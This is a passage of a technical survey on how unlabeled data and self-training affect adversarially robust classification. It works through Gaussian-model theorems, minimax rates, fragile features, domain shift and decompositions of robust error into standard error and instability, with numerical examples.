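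Other problems can require on the order of d inputs. If σ² grows in proportion to d, so that the extra variance along μ is only a constant multiple of the variance elsewhere, then √(n₀d) is of order d. Wainwright's theorem also has to cover such cases. In the Gaussian model as Schmidt and colleagues scaled it, the extra variance grows with the dimension, and the theorem does not use this.

### Expectation–maximization

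A third route is expectation–maximization (EM). Its guesses at the labels are soft, which means that they reflect how likely each input is to belong to either class under the current estimate θ of μ. If σ is known and the classes are equally likely, one round of guessing and re-estimating is

θ_new = (1/m)·Σ tanh(θᵀxᵢ/σ²)·xᵢ.

The hyperbolic tangent is the expected label of xᵢ, assuming θ is correct. It is close to +1 or −1 when the label is clear and close to 0 when it is uncertain. Self-training uses sign(θᵀxᵢ) instead.

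Carmon and colleagues compare self-training with two steps of EM. These steps correspond to self-training's two averages, the first with known labels and the second with pseudo-labels. In high dimension, the two methods are very similar. With ten labels in the example, the quantity inside the tanh typically has a magnitude of about a thousand, so nearly every soft label is practically +1 or −1. These labels are far too confident because EM treats its estimate of μ as exact.

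When θ is very short, the tanh is almost linear, so θ_new is approximately the sample covariance matrix times θ, divided by σ². Multiplying by this matrix repeatedly is the power method, a standard way to compute the first principal component. The formula for EM therefore has self-training at one extreme and principal component analysis at the other.

More rounds of EM may not help if the learner reuses the same inputs. After one round in the example with 2,100 inputs, θ contains a small share of every input, multiplied by that input's pseudo-label. When EM computes θᵀxᵢ in the next round, this share contributes about 48 million in favor of the old pseudo-label, while the signal from all the other inputs contributes only about 7 million in favor of the true label. The second round therefore changes almost no pseudo-labels. EM can correct the wrong ones only with more than about 15,000 inputs,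 or with a fresh batch in each round, as in Oymak and Gulcu's analysis. The power method avoids this problem because it never rounds its weights to ±1.

### What a label is worth at best

These are particular methods, and a better one might exist. Statisticians address this with minimax rates, which describe how fast the error of the best possible method falls in the worst case as data accumulate. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, derived such rates for standard error in a Gaussian model with two classes. They set the noise to 1 and call the length of the class mean s, which corresponds to √d/σ here. The excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible one. For s up to 1, and leaving out a factor that all three cases share, the rates are:

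- d/(s·n) with n labeled examples alone
- d/(s³·m) with m unlabeled inputs and just enough labels to fix the sign
- d/(s·n + s³·m) with both, as long as this is below s

An unlabeled input is therefore worth s² of a labeled one. When the classes overlap so much that s = 0.1, it takes a hundred unlabeled inputs to replace one label. The rates also imply that combining the two kinds of data achieves little. The sum in the last denominator is at most twice its larger term, so apart from constants, a combined method can at best halve the excess error of the better single source. Țifrea and colleagues conclude that no method improves on the rates of both. One optimal method simply looks at s, n and m and then picks either the supervised average or the principal component with a sign from the labels. (If s is too low for either to work, it outputs zero.)

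Constants can still matter in practice. Țifrea and colleagues took a weighted average of a supervised estimate and one from EM, in two dimensions with 20 labeled and 2,000 unlabeled examples. The average beat both estimates at every s they tried, and its gain over the better one was largest at moderate s. On ten binary classification tasks with real data, the average and self-training could also beat both.

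The Gaussian model of robust learning is in a different range, because s equals (d/n₀)^(1/4), which is about 32 in the example. For s above 1, Țifrea and colleagues report that labeled and unlabeled inputs give the same error rate for estimating μ, √(d/m). This error is small compared with s once m is well above d/s², which is again √(n₀d). Determining the sign takes on the order of log(m)/s² labels, which is far below one in the example, so a single label is enough. Their proofs assume at least on the order of d unlabeled inputs and do not cover the √d range, but their rates fit the comparison in the table, where 980 unlabeled inputs and one label were as effective as 970 labels.

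Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove minimax bounds for robust error as well as standard error, and the number of plain unlabeled inputs does not appear in them. Such inputs can improve the error by a constant factor, but the rate depends on the number of labels. (Their title refers mainly to inputs with extra attributes, for example a photograph of a whole face when the task is to predict gender from the hairstyle. Such attributes can act as noisy labels, and they do improve the rate.)

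The two results assume different prior knowledge. Xing and colleagues consider a family of distributions in which the learner knows the form of the relationship between input and label, but not how the inputs are distributed. In the worst case over this family, the inputs carry no information about the boundary between the classes. In the Gaussian model, the learner knows that the inputs form two round clouds, which is why the direction of greatest variance is useful. Xing and colleagues also assume that the dimension is small compared with the number of examples, whereas the gap between standard and robust learning appears when the dimension is large.

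Their simulation shows that pseudo-labels can add little in low dimension. It used Gaussian data with five input coordinates, 100 labels, and an attacker who could move each input by up to 0.1. Adversarial training on the labeled data alone gave an excess robust error of 0.0096. Adding 20,000 inputs with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier lowered it only to 0.0091, while using the true labels for the same inputs lowered it to 0.0005. A likely reason is that a linear classifier fitted to another linear classifier's pseudo-labels can reproduce them exactly, including the mistakes. The simple average in the Gaussian theorems is not fitted to the pseudo-labels in this way, and in high dimension it retains little of the first classifier. The inputs themselves were informative enough in this simulation, because s was 1, and at that value the rates of Țifrea and colleagues imply that an unlabeled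 input is about as useful as a labeled one. Using the first principal component of the 20,000 inputs as the classifier, with its sign taken from the labels, should have come close to the result with true labels.

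## What happens when the Gaussian model's assumptions change

The guarantee for self-training assumes that every unlabeled input belongs to one of the two classes, that the learner has at least n₀ labels, that the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, and that labeled and unlabeled inputs follow the same distribution. Real datasets can violate any of these. Some violations only raise the number of inputs the learner needs, while others make plain self-training fail no matter how many inputs it has.

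### Unlabeled inputs that belong to neither class

Unlabeled data collected in bulk will include some inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues model this by letting only a share α of the m unlabeled inputs come from the two classes. The rest are noise with mean zero and the same variance σ² in each coordinate. The learner does not know which inputs are relevant, so it pseudo-labels and averages all of them.

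Their Theorem 3 guarantees an expected robust error of at most 0.001 with n₀ labels and

m ≥ 288·(ε²/α²)·√(d/n₀)·n₀.

This is the earlier requirement divided by α². Since αm of the inputs are relevant, the number of relevant inputs needed grows as 1/α. Irrelevant inputs therefore do more harm than just diluting the data. If they only diluted it, the learner would need the same number of relevant inputs as before, and the total would grow as 1/α.

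The extra cost arises in the average. An irrelevant input adds noise to the sum but no copy of μ, so the final weight vector is

θ = αγμ + δ,

where γ is one minus twice the share of wrong pseudo-labels among the relevant inputs. The signal shrinks by the factor α. The noise δ does not shrink, because every input contributes to it, relevant or not. Its length is about σ√(d/m), so the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to α√m. If α falls by half, m must rise fourfold to restore the ratio.

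In the example with ten million dimensions, n₀ = 10, ε = 1/4 and ten labels, self-training needs about 2,100 inputs for a robust error of about 0.1%. If half the inputs are irrelevant, it needs about 8,400 for the same error, of which 4,200 are relevant. If nine out of ten are irrelevant, it needs about 210,000, of which 21,000 are relevant. A learner with 2,100 relevant inputs mixed with 18,900 irrelevant ones would have a robust error above 99%, although the relevant inputs alone would give an error of about 0.1%.

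The second half of Theorem 3 shows that the factor 1/α² does not come from a loose proof. There is a constant c such that, if every coordinate of μ is 1 and

m ≤ c·(ε²/α²)·√(d/n₀)·n₀,

the expected robust error of self-training is at least ½(1 − 1/d). The proof first bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of θ from above by 2α√(m/n₀). It then shows that the weights of θ are spread fairly evenly over the coordinates, so that an attack can lower the ratio by a fixed fraction of the maximum, ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). When m is too small, the attack removes the whole signal. The upper bound on the ratio allows for γ = 1, so even perfect pseudo-labels on the relevant inputs would not avoid the failure.

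This negative result applies to self-training with the plain average. Other methods can do better, because the inputs themselves contain some evidence about which of them are relevant. With irrelevant inputs in the mixture, the variance along μ is σ² + αd, and the approximate formula for the principal component becomes

cos²(angle) ≈ (1 − n₀/(α²m)) / (1 + σ²/(αm)),  for m > n₀/α².

Once m is well above n₀/α², the number of inputs this method needs grows only as 1/α. An irrelevant input does not align consistently with the others, so it gets a weight close to zero in the principal component. The table compares the two methods in the example, again for a robust error of about 0.1%.

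| Share of relevant inputs | Self-training, ten labels | Principal component, one label |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2,100 | 980 |
| 1/2 | 8,400 | 2,000 |
| 1/10 | 210,000 | 11,000 |

The advantage of the principal component depends on how the irrelevant inputs are distributed. Suppose they cluster around a mean μ₂ that has the same length as μ and is perpendicular to it. If they make up more than half of the inputs, the principal component is close to μ₂, and the method finds the wrong line. Self-training is slower but less prone to this error, since its pseudo-labels start from labeled examples of the right classes. Carmon and colleagues note that their conclusions would be similar for irrelevant inputs with a mean nearly perpendicular to μ.

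Theorem 3 also requires α²√(d/n₀) to exceed a constant. The proof allows for noise that lowers γ by up to √2·(n₀/d)^(1/4)/α, and this reduction must stay below the guaranteed γ of 1/6. In the example, the reduction is 0.09 for α = 1/2, which leaves some signal. For α = 1/10 it is 0.45, so the proof guarantees nothing, although the approximate formulas suggest that self-training still works. However, θ leans further towards the first classifier's weight vector w, and more inputs cannot remove this lean. With unlimited inputs and α = 1/10, the angle between θ and μ would level off at about 19°, compared with 1.3° when all inputs are relevant. Both angles are small enough for robustness in this example.

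### Fewer than n₀ labels

The guarantee also assumes at least n₀ labels, which keep the first classifier's error below about 1/3. With fewer labels, more pseudo-labels are wrong and γ is smaller. By the formula for labeled data, the first classifier has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

s = √(n/n₀)

when n is below n₀ and d is large. Its standard error is Q(s), so on average γ = 1 − 2Q(s), which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −s and s. Near zero the normal density is almost flat, with a height of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4. For small s the probability is therefore about 2s × 0.4, and

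γ ≈ 0.8·√(n/n₀).

One pseudo-labeled input is worth γ² of a labeled one, now about 0.64·n/n₀, so the learner needs about 1.6·n₀/n pseudo-labeled inputs to replace each labeled one. With half as many labels, it needs roughly twice as many unlabeled inputs.

| Labels | Error of the first classifier | Inputs needed | Inputs according to the n₀/n rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 2,100 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 24% | 3,600 | 3,000 |
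| 2 | 33% | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 1 | 38% | 16,000 | 15,000 |

The table is for the same example, with n₀ = 10 and all inputs relevant. The rule is too optimistic when n is close to n₀, because the normal density falls off as s grows, so γ no longer rises in proportion to s. At n = n₀ the approximation gives γ = 0.8, but the correct value is 0.68. A weak first classifier and irrelevant inputs each increase the number of inputs needed, and these increases multiply. With one label and α = 1/10, self-training would need more than 1.5 million inputs.

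The rule fails in a more serious way when n is extremely small compared with n₀. It ignores the lean towards w, which has a length of about 0.8σ for a weak first classifier, according to the formula of Oymak and Gulcu. The signal has a length of about 0.8·√(n/n₀)·√d. The signal is the longer of the two only if

n > n₀·√(n₀/d).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.01, so even one label is far above the threshold. With n₀ = 10,000 and d = 100 million, the threshold is 100 labels, and a classifier trained on one label is wrong 49.6% of the time. After one round of self-training with unlimited inputs, the signal-to-noise ratio reaches only about 1.0. An attack with ε = 1/4 lowers it by about 2.0, which leaves a robust error of 84%. Using the n₀/n rule, we would have predicted success with enough inputs.

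A second round of pseudo-labeling solves this problem. The first round's classifier misclassifies only 16% of unaltered inputs. If it pseudo-labels a large fresh batch, the signal is much longer than the lean, and the next classifier, trained on that batch, is almost perfectly robust.

Two rounds also need far fewer inputs in the running example. Suppose the learner has one label and first uses 500 unlabeled inputs. The resulting classifier has an error of about 4%, so its pseudo-labels are nearly as good as true labels, and a fresh batch of about 1,150 inputs is enough for a robust error of 0.1%. The total is 1,650 inputs instead of 16,000. One round needs so many more mainly because the weak first classifier labels the entire collection.

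In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for many such rounds. They don't assume normal noise, only that the noise distribution looks the same in every direction, peaks at the center and meets mild conditions on its tails. In each round, they take a small gradient step on a fresh batch instead of averaging, then rescale the weight vector to length 1. If the first classifier's error is below a fixed constant, the standard error comes within η of the lowest possible after about d/η² unlabeled inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

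The fixed constant allows the "weak" first classifier very little error. It depends on the shape of the noise, and for normal noise the theorem's formula gives at most 0.16%. The first classifier must therefore already be right at least 99.8% of the time, and no classifier in the table above is that accurate. The theorem also assumes that the distance between the classes stays fixed as d grows, and it covers only standard error. It is better evidence that self-training does not require exactly normal noise than that it can start from a poor classifier.

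More rounds can also increase overfitting. He, Yan and Tan (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, study the gap between test loss and training loss over repeated rounds in a two-class Gaussian model. For a fixed number of examples, the gap shrinks in the first few rounds and then levels off if the noise is below a critical level. Above that level, the classes overlap so much that the gap grows with every round, although regularization, which penalizes large weights, can reduce the growth. They saw the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR images, where the gap's behavior depended on how hard the classes were to tell apart. In the running example, the classes hardly overlap. A growing gap between losses also does not necessarily mean that the classifier's error rate rises.

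### Fragile features

So far, a more accurate estimate of μ has always given a more robust classifier. This can change if the noise differs between coordinates, because the most accurate classifier may then rely on coordinates whose signal an adversary can easily reverse.

Suppose an adversary can shift each of 200 coordinates by up to ε = 0.25. In the first 100, the mean is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. In the other 100, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.2. Without an attack, the second group is more informative, because its mean equals its standard deviation, while the first group's mean is only a fifth of its standard deviation. But the adversary can reverse the sign of the second group's mean, from 0.2 to −0.05, while the same shift only lowers the first group's mean from 1 to 0.75.

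If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in coordinate j, the most accurate classifier has weights μⱼ/σⱼ². That makes 0.04 for a noisy coordinate and 5 for a fragile one. The average score for the correct class is

100 × 0.04 × 1 + 100 × 5 × 0.2 = 104,

and its standard deviation is √104 ≈ 10.2. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore also 10.2, and the standard error is practically zero. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.25 × 504 = 126. The average score falls to −22, the ratio to −2.16, and the robust error is about 98%.

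To find the best weights under attack, suppose that each weight θⱼ has the same sign as μⱼ, since the opposite sign can only hurt. After the worst attack, coordinate j contributes |θⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε) to the average score. If |μⱼ| is below ε, this contribution is negative for any weight except zero, so the classifier should ignore the coordinate. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the weights that make the average score as large as possible relative to its spread:

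θⱼ = sign(μⱼ)·(|μⱼ| − ε)₊ / σⱼ²,

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The robust error of this classifier is

Q( √( Σⱼ (|μⱼ| − ε)₊² / σⱼ² ) ).

In the example, the weights are 0.03 for the noisy coordinates and 0 for the fragile ones. The sum is 100 × 0.75²/25 = 2.25, its square root is 1.5, and the robust error is Q(1.5), or about 7%. The standard error rises to 2.3% because the classifier no longer uses the most informative coordinates.

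Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) state the general result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simplifying earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. The result also covers noise that is correlated between coordinates and many other kinds of perturbation, and they show that no classifier, linear or not, has a lower robust error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) likewise find in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best linear classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations shrinks every mean towards zero by ε. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) analyses a case with two groups of coordinates and equal noise, where the robust classifier also gives zero weight to the group whose mean is below ε.

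Different noise levels alone do not create the conflict. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) consider noise that is independent between coordinates and classes that are equally likely. They prove that the most accurate classifier is then also the most robust one if and only if all nonzero coordinates of μ have the same size and that size is at least ε. If all 200 means were 1, every coordinate would lose a quarter of its signal, and the best weights would stay in the same proportions whatever the noise. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider this much symmetry unrealistic.

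They also show that the conflict has little effect on standard error when ε is small, because the gap in standard error between the two optimal classifiers grows at most as ε². One condition for this bound is that an attack can remove no more than half of the most accurate classifier's average score, which limits ε to about 0.1 in the example. At ε = 0.25, the attack removes more than the whole score, so the bound does not apply.

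In Carmon and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model, the coordinates of μ may also differ in size, but this does no harm. Every coordinate has the same noise, so one with a small mean gets a small weight. The total signal is also so large that an attack can remove less than half of it. In the example with fragile features, however, the coordinates that an attack can reverse have low noise and therefore get large weights.

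### Robust training in the second stage

An accurate but fragile classifier can produce very good pseudo-labels because the learner applies this first classifier only to unaltered inputs. The most accurate classifier has 98% robust error, but it almost never errs on unaltered inputs.

A learner with one labeled input (x, y) and 1,000 unlabeled inputs can divide each coordinate of yx by that coordinate's variance over the unlabeled inputs and use the result as the weight vector of its first classifier. The variance is about 26 for the noisy coordinates and 0.08 for the fragile ones. This classifier typically mislabels fewer than one in a thousand unaltered inputs, so almost all the pseudo-labels are correct.

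The robust error now depends on how the learner trains in the second stage. Standard training aims for the lowest standard error, so it produces weights close to μⱼ/σⱼ² and a robust error of about 98%. More unlabeled inputs bring the classifier closer to the one with the lowest standard error, but do not help against the attack. If the learner instead estimates the means and noise levels from the pseudo-labeled inputs and applies the formula with (|μⱼ| − ε)₊, its robust error is about 7.1%, close to the optimum of 6.7%. Adversarial training would lead to the same classifier with enough inputs, because for a given spread of scores, its loss is lowest when the average score after the attack is highest.

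Plain averaging is an exception in this example because it uses the weights μⱼ without dividing by the noise variance, so it gives the fragile coordinates only a fifth as much weight as the noisy ones.

| Classifier | Weight on noisy coordinates | Weight on fragile coordinates | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.04 | 5 | practically zero | 98% |
| Plain average | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
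| Most robust | 0.03 | 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

So the plain self-training procedure of Carmon and colleagues would work here even though it ignores the adversary, but this depends on the number of fragile coordinates. With 10,000 of them instead of 100, their small weights add up, and the attack removes 525 from an average score of only 500. The robust error of the plain average is then about 69%. The most robust classifier's error stays at 6.7%, because it ignores these coordinates however many there are.

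This resembles neural networks more closely than the original Gaussian model does. Fragile features may be one reason why standard training in both stages left Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with no robustness. The example shows that such a failure need not come from bad pseudo-labels, and that a learner can keep the same pseudo-labels and change only the second stage.

Labels, unlabeled inputs and a different training method can't help if the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in every coordinate. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with the same noise of variance 1 and the same ε = 6/√d. In the first, the mean is 6 in a single coordinate and zero elsewhere. In the second, the mean is 6/√d in every coordinate. Without an attack, the lowest possible error is about one in a billion for both. Under attack, the first stays easy in high dimension. In the second,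 the adversary can move both class means to zero, so no classifier does better than chance.

### Unlabeled inputs from another domain

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, drop the assumption that labeled and unlabeled inputs follow the same distribution. In their model, a normally distributed vector passes through a fixed and possibly nonlinear function, and the learner applies a linear rule to features of the result. The Gaussian model is a special case. They measure the shift between domains by how far the class means move, divided by the distance between the two class means in the unlabeled domain. If this ratio is below a constant of at most 1/4, a fixed number of labels and on the order of ε²√d·log d shifted inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, which is nearly the same growth as without a shift. If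 the ratio can be 1/2 or more, the robust error in the worst case is at least 49%. Such shifts include domains whose means are perpendicular to μ, so the learner cannot infer the direction of μ from their inputs. Other shifts of this size are harmless, such as halving the length of μ without changing its direction. Deng and colleagues use that shift to prove that shifted inputs can do at least as well as unshifted ones, but both robust errors go to zero under the theorem's conditions, so it is weak evidence of an advantage. Even when the two domains' means are far apart, unlabeled inputs can help if the classes differ in the same k coordinates in both domains. The learner can then identify these coordinates from the unlabeled inputs and ignore the rest, which reduces the number of labels it needs from the order of √d to the order of √k, up to logarithmic factors.

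## Splitting robust error into accuracy and stability

Most of the results so far depend on the data having a particular shape, usually two round clouds of points. Zhai and colleagues also prove an inequality that holds for any distribution and any classifier, which gives a more general reason why unlabeled inputs could help with robustness. A classifier can fail under attack because it misclassifies the original input or because an allowed change to the input alters its prediction. Checking whether a prediction changes does not require the correct label.

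Suppose that f(x′) ≠ y for some allowed alteration x′ of x. Then either f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ≠ f(x), since otherwise f(x′) would equal y. Taking probabilities over the pairs (x, y) gives

robust error ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some allowed x′ ).

The first probability is the standard error. We can call the second the instability of f. It does not contain y, so it depends only on f and the distribution of the inputs.

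Theorem 1 of Zhai and colleagues combines this inequality with a textbook bound on standard error. With probability at least 1 − δ over n labeled examples, every classifier f in a class F satisfies

robust error ≤ instability + training error + Rad(F) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The training error is the share of labeled examples that f mislabels when there is no attack. Rad(F), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the classifiers in F can fit random labels on the same inputs. Labeled data can lower the last three terms, and unlabeled data can lower the instability.

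*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TRADES training method, gives a closely related decomposition. Robust error is exactly the sum of standard error and "boundary error", the probability that f classifies x correctly but some allowed change to x alters its prediction. Boundary error still depends on the labels, because it counts only inputs that f classifies correctly. Zhai and colleagues drop this condition, which removes the term's dependence on labels but turns the equation into an inequality.

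Uesato and colleagues use the same inequality and credit the decomposition to Zhang and colleagues. They point out that instability is usually the larger problem. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network they cite, the robust error of 54% consists of 13 points of standard error and 41 points of boundary error.

### How loose the inequality can be

The sum counts an input twice if f mislabels it and is also unstable there. If f gives different predictions at x and x′, at least one of them is wrong, and since x itself counts as an allowed alteration, every unstable input is a robust error. Robust error is therefore at least as large as the instability. It is also at least as large as the standard error, so the sum is at most twice the robust error. A learner that could minimize the sum exactly would get a robust error of at most twice the lowest possible in its class.

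The three invented classifiers below show what can happen within this factor of two.

| Classifier | Standard error | Instability | Both at once | Sum | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Minimizing the sum would select A, although B is more robust. B and C have the same standard error and instability, but C's robust error is twice as high because its misclassified and unstable inputs overlap less. Measuring this overlap requires labels.

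This helps to explain a result in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A learner may be unable to identify the most robust classifier in its class even when given the exact standard error of every classifier and the exact probability of the region where each one is unstable. The difficulty disappears if some classifier in the class has zero robust error, because both terms are then zero for that classifier and their sum equals its robust error. The paper proves that a learner can succeed in this case with enough unlabeled data alongside its labels.

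### Training losses

Networks are trained with gradients, but a count of wrong or changed predictions has no useful gradient, so practical methods replace both terms with smooth losses.

For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction. Zhang and colleagues minimize the average of

φ( f(x)·y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ),

where φ is a decreasing loss such as log₂(1 + e^(−t)). If an alteration reverses the sign of the score, f(x)·f(x′) is negative and φ is at least 1, so the average of the second term is at least the instability. A small λ puts more emphasis on stability. Zhang and colleagues evaluated both terms on labeled data, although the second one contains no label.

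The "online targets" of Uesato and colleagues use a similar loss on unlabeled inputs. If p(·|x) denotes the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the loss for one input is

max over x′ of KL( p̂(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The hat marks a frozen copy of the network's current parameters, so the gradient moves the prediction at x′ towards the prediction at x, which stays fixed. An attack with several gradient steps searches for the worst x′.

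This loss is only loosely related to instability. If an alteration shifts the probabilities of two classes from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the predicted label changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. If it instead lowers the predicted class's probability from 99% to 60%, the label stays the same but the divergence is about 0.46. So a low average divergence does not guarantee low instability.

*MaxMatch* (2022) derives an explicit bound on robust error from cross-entropy losses, but the bound is uninformative because it is always at least 1, and no error rate can exceed 1. It requires every class probability to lie between some ε and 1 − ε, and multiplies the stability loss by 1/(n_c·ε·log(1/(1 − ε))), where n_c is the number of classes. The proof relies on the fact that cross-entropy is always at least n_c·ε·log(1/(1 − ε)), even when the two predictions agree perfectly, so the multiplied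 stability loss is never below 1.

Zhai and colleagues treat the network's current prediction at x as the correct label. They attack each unlabeled input x to get x′ and compute the cross-entropy between this label and the prediction at x′. They then add the average, weighted by λ, to an ordinary adversarial training loss on the labeled examples. Their method differs from online targets mainly in using a single label instead of all the class probabilities. It also generalizes virtual adversarial training, an older semi-supervised method that uses a one-step attack. In their experiments, the one-step version left the network with almost no robustness.

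The "fixed targets" of Uesato and colleagues are pseudo-labels from a first classifier g, and the final classifier f learns from them by adversarial training, much as in robust self-training. The targets never change during training, so the loss does not measure the instability of f, but the argument from the beginning still works with g(x) in place of f(x):

robust error of f ≤ standard error of g + P( f(x′) ≠ g(x) for some allowed x′ ).

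The last term again contains no label. But this version cannot guarantee that f has a lower error than g, even though f is far better in the Gaussian model. In the earlier example with ten labels and 2,100 unlabeled inputs, g mislabels about 16% of inputs and f has a robust error of about 0.1%. Since f is nearly always right, it disagrees with g on about 16% of inputs, and the right-hand side comes to about 32%. The bound is so loose because it does not account for the averaging that cancels most of g's mistakes.

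### Estimating instability from a sample

The instability in Theorem 1 is a probability under the true distribution of the inputs, which the learner does not know. For one fixed classifier, this is a minor problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of unstable inputs among 10,000 fresh ones is within 1.4 percentage points of the true instability with 95% probability. (This assumes that we can tell whether an input is unstable. For a network, an attack that fails to change the prediction does not prove that no allowed change would, so measured instability tends to be too low.)

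A learner, however, chooses its classifier because it looks stable on the sample. A guarantee for the chosen classifier usually requires uniform convergence, meaning that the measured and true values are close for all classifiers in the class at once. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its classifiers can produce every possible labeling. A finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence for standard error but not for instability.

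To see why, suppose a million equally likely inputs lie far apart and all have the label −1. For every subset A of them, the class contains a classifier that answers +1 at one altered copy of each input in A and −1 everywhere else. No two classifiers answer +1 at the same point, so the VC dimension is only 1. Every classifier is perfectly accurate on the unaltered inputs, and each is unstable on exactly the inputs in its subset A.

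Suppose the learner has 1,000 unlabeled inputs. One of the classifiers is stable on all of them and unstable on every other input. Its measured instability is zero, but its true instability is at least 99.9%. The data give the learner no way to distinguish it from the classifier that always answers −1.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) proves that the VC dimension relevant to robust error can exceed that of the class by any amount. Choosing the classifier with the lowest robust error on the sample may then fail, even though another learning rule succeeds. According to *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, minimizing robust error on the sample does work if the regions where the classifiers are unstable also form a class of finite VC dimension.

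Zhai and colleagues suggest that unlabeled data can mitigate such failures. Their inequality shifts the need for more data from labeled to unlabeled inputs, which may be cheaper, but it does not specify how many are needed. They leave that question for broader classes to future work. Even in the Gaussian model, the lower bound on the total number of inputs means that many may be needed.

### Stable classifiers that are wrong

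A classifier that always gives the same answer has zero instability. In the Gaussian model, the weight vector −μ is exactly as stable as μ and gets nearly every input wrong. A learner needs labels to exclude such classifiers, and the number of labels depends on how many stable candidates there are.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers are perfectly stable, one never errs, and the others each err on at least 10% of inputs. About 94 labels are then enough to identify the right one with 95% probability. Choosing among a trillion candidates under the same conditions would take about 291 labels. Unlabeled inputs can therefore reduce the need for labels by ruling out unstable candidates, but only if few stable ones remain.

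Theorem 1 does not capture this saving, because Rad(F) is computed over the whole class, not just its stable members. In the Gaussian example with ten million dimensions, linear classifiers can fit any labels on up to ten million inputs. Rad(F) is therefore 1 for any smaller number of labels, and the bound gives no guarantee. With ten labels and δ = 5%, the last term of the bound alone is about 1.3. The results that one or ten labels suffice depend on the Gaussian model and do not follow from Theorem 1.

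Too large a weight on the unlabeled loss can also make training favor a constant classifier. With two equally common classes, a constant classifier has a robust error of 50% and no instability. A classifier with a standard error of 5% and an instability of 10% on different inputs has a robust error of 15%. If training minimizes labeled robust error plus λ times instability, the constant classifier has the lower loss once λ exceeds 3.5. Zhai and colleagues used weights from 0.1 to 0.3 and found that training had trouble converging above 0.5, but they do not say why. Fixed targets avoid this failure, because a constant classifier cannot match pseudo-labels that vary across inputs.

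Sometimes no classifier is both accurate and stable. Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of length ε with alternating labels, and let the adversary move an input by up to ε. The classifier that follows the labels has no standard error, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can always move an input into a neighboring segment. A constant classifier's standard and robust errors are both 50%.

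Every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% here. Two inputs that are exactly ε apart in neighboring segments have opposite labels. If the classifier gives them the same label, it is wrong about one of them. If it labels both correctly, the adversary can move each input to the other's position, and both become robust errors. Either way, at least one input in each pair is a robust error. Unlabeled data can't change this, because the limit comes from the labels and the size of the perturbation.

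### Soft labels and an adversary that shifts the distribution

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) instead uses distributionally robust optimization. Its adversary can shift the whole data distribution, as long as the average movement of the inputs stays within a limit. Because the limit applies to the average rather than to each input, the adversary can move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest alone. The experiments measure movement by squared distance and do not allow labels to change. With this measure, the limit must be at least ε²d to include every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε.

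Najafi and colleagues replace the budget with a price γ. The adversarial loss of an input x with label y becomes

L(x, y) = max over x′ of [ loss at (x′, y) − γ·cost of moving x to x′ ].

For an unlabeled input, the method computes this adversarial loss, L(x, y), for every possible label y and gives each label a weight, or soft label, proportional to exp(λ·L(x, y)). If two labels have losses of 0.2 and 2.2, λ = −1 gives them weights of 88% and 12%. A negative λ is "optimistic" because it favors the labels that already fit the classifier, and a positive λ is "pessimistic". *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) uses the soft labels to prevent overfitting. Without an adversary, λ = −∞ gives pseudo-labeling and λ = −1 gives expectation–maximization.

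The most optimistic setting uses the lowest adversarial loss over the possible labels for each input. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and that the adversary has a fixed limit on how far it can move each input. If f is stable at x, the label f(x) has an adversarial loss of 0. If f is unstable at x, every label has an adversarial loss of 1. The average of the lowest losses over the inputs is therefore exactly the instability of f.

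Najafi and colleagues prove that their training algorithm approaches a point where the loss is locally flat, which need not be a good classifier. After T steps, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√T, plus an error from solving the attack approximately. The theorem requires a smooth loss, but their networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 use leaky ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. With ten classes and 4,000 labels among 50,000 images, training can take up to about nine times as much computation as supervised training by their formula, though they describe the increase as slight. A faster variant considers only the most plausible labels.

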